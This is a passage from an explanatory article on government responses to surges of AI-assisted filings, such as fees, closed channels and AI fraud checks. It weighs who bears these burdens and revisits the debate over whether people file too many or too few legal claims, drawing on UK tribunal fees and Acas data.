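|---|---|---|---|
| Making filing harder | 14 | 17 percent | Japan blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation |
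| Small redesigns | 13 | 15 percent | South Korea introduced a service for checking whether case numbers are real |
| AI tools | 21 | 25 percent | Brazil improved its detection of AI-generated medical certificates |

Schmitz and colleagues think that the responses so far appear to have worked, but they did not measure the results.

Almost all the AI tools handle a single step, such as checking for fraud or, in one British case, analyzing sentiment in comments on local planning. Such tools probably shorten the wait only a little, so they should attract few new filings. Using AI to decide routine cases could shorten it much more, but laws against automated decisions often prevent this for now.

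Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to make filing harder in an emergency, because nothing else works quickly enough. An office that already takes payments can raise a fee quickly, and closing an online channel is easier still. Replacing free text with forms or building an identity system requires several agencies to cooperate, often needs a new law, and can take years or decades. Tight budgets limit hiring. A government that has not prepared before a surge therefore has few other options.

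Cutting benefits or narrowing eligibility would also reduce claims, and unlike the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, these measures would not become less effective as AI improves. But legislatures usually have to approve such changes, and people who need the money would lose it.

Making filing harder mostly hurts people with little money, little time or little experience with computers. A £100 fee is a minor expense for a company but may equal a week's food budget for someone claiming unpaid wages. In-person appointments are hard for people who can't get time off work. Someone who floods an office with filings on purpose may just pay the fee. Many countries prohibit fees for welfare applications, so benefits offices there would have to rely on other obstacles.

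Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments prepare now by identifying the most exposed services, adding digital identity to them, and finding out which responses the law allows. Court claims and tax returns are probably among the most exposed, because they can be worth a lot of money and their difficulty used to keep many people from filing.

### Too many filings or too few?

People have long disagreed about whether an office should try to reduce demand at all. George and Guthrie describe two camps among American legal scholars. One thinks Americans sue too much, and points out that civil filings in state courts grew by 30 percent between 1984 and 2000, while the population grew by 19.5 percent. The other thinks Americans sue too little, and compares lawsuits with injuries. A Harvard study of New York hospitals found eight patients injured by malpractice for every malpractice claim.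 Both comparisons can be accurate, so counting AI-driven filings will not settle the dispute.

The camps also disagree about who benefits from a lawsuit. When the British government planned its tribunal fees, it assumed that a claim benefits only the people directly involved, which implies that people will overuse a free tribunal. But a worker who wins unpaid wages may also prompt other employers to pay on time, and a judgment can clarify the law for people who never go to court. If these benefits are large, some induced filings are worth having even when they cost more to decide than the claimant gains. The UK Supreme Court added that people with arguable claims have a right to bring them even if they eventually lose.

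On the other side, judges and examiners have limited hours, and they can't spend the same hour on two filings, as Griffin pointed out in her ruling. Naito argues that the right to file is not a right to an immediate decision, by analogy with hospitals, which accept everyone but treat the most urgent patients first. If examiners skim every application to keep up, an applicant with a good invention doesn't get the examination the office exists to provide.

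An overloaded office always rations its attention, if only through long waits or hasty reviews, but it can choose who bears the burden. The British fees and the closure of American Social Security offices both suggest that general obstacles keep out good claims at least as readily as bad ones. Limits that affect only the heaviest users, such as one entry per person or a maximum length, are easier to defend, but they still need exceptions because a complicated case may need a long document.

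George and Guthrie think both camps are partly right. In their view, people with important legal claims should be able to take them to court, and many others would do better with something quicker and less formal. George and Guthrie therefore support the "multi-door courthouse", which would offer mediation and other ways of settling disputes alongside trials. Governments would expand all of these together, as some cities have expanded roads and public transport.

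Britain tried only part of this, making conciliation compulsory while tribunals were expensive. Acas received about 83,000 cases in 2014–15, compared with about 78,000 disputes that went to Acas or a tribunal in the last full year before the fees. But in a survey of Acas users, only 31 percent had reached a formal settlement, and the Ministry of Justice thought the true figure was closer to 15 percent. Another 19 percent had neither resolved the dispute through Acas nor gone to a tribunal, and a quarter of those said the fees were a reason. Cheap conciliation is a weaker substitute for a hearing when the employer knows the worker can't afford one.
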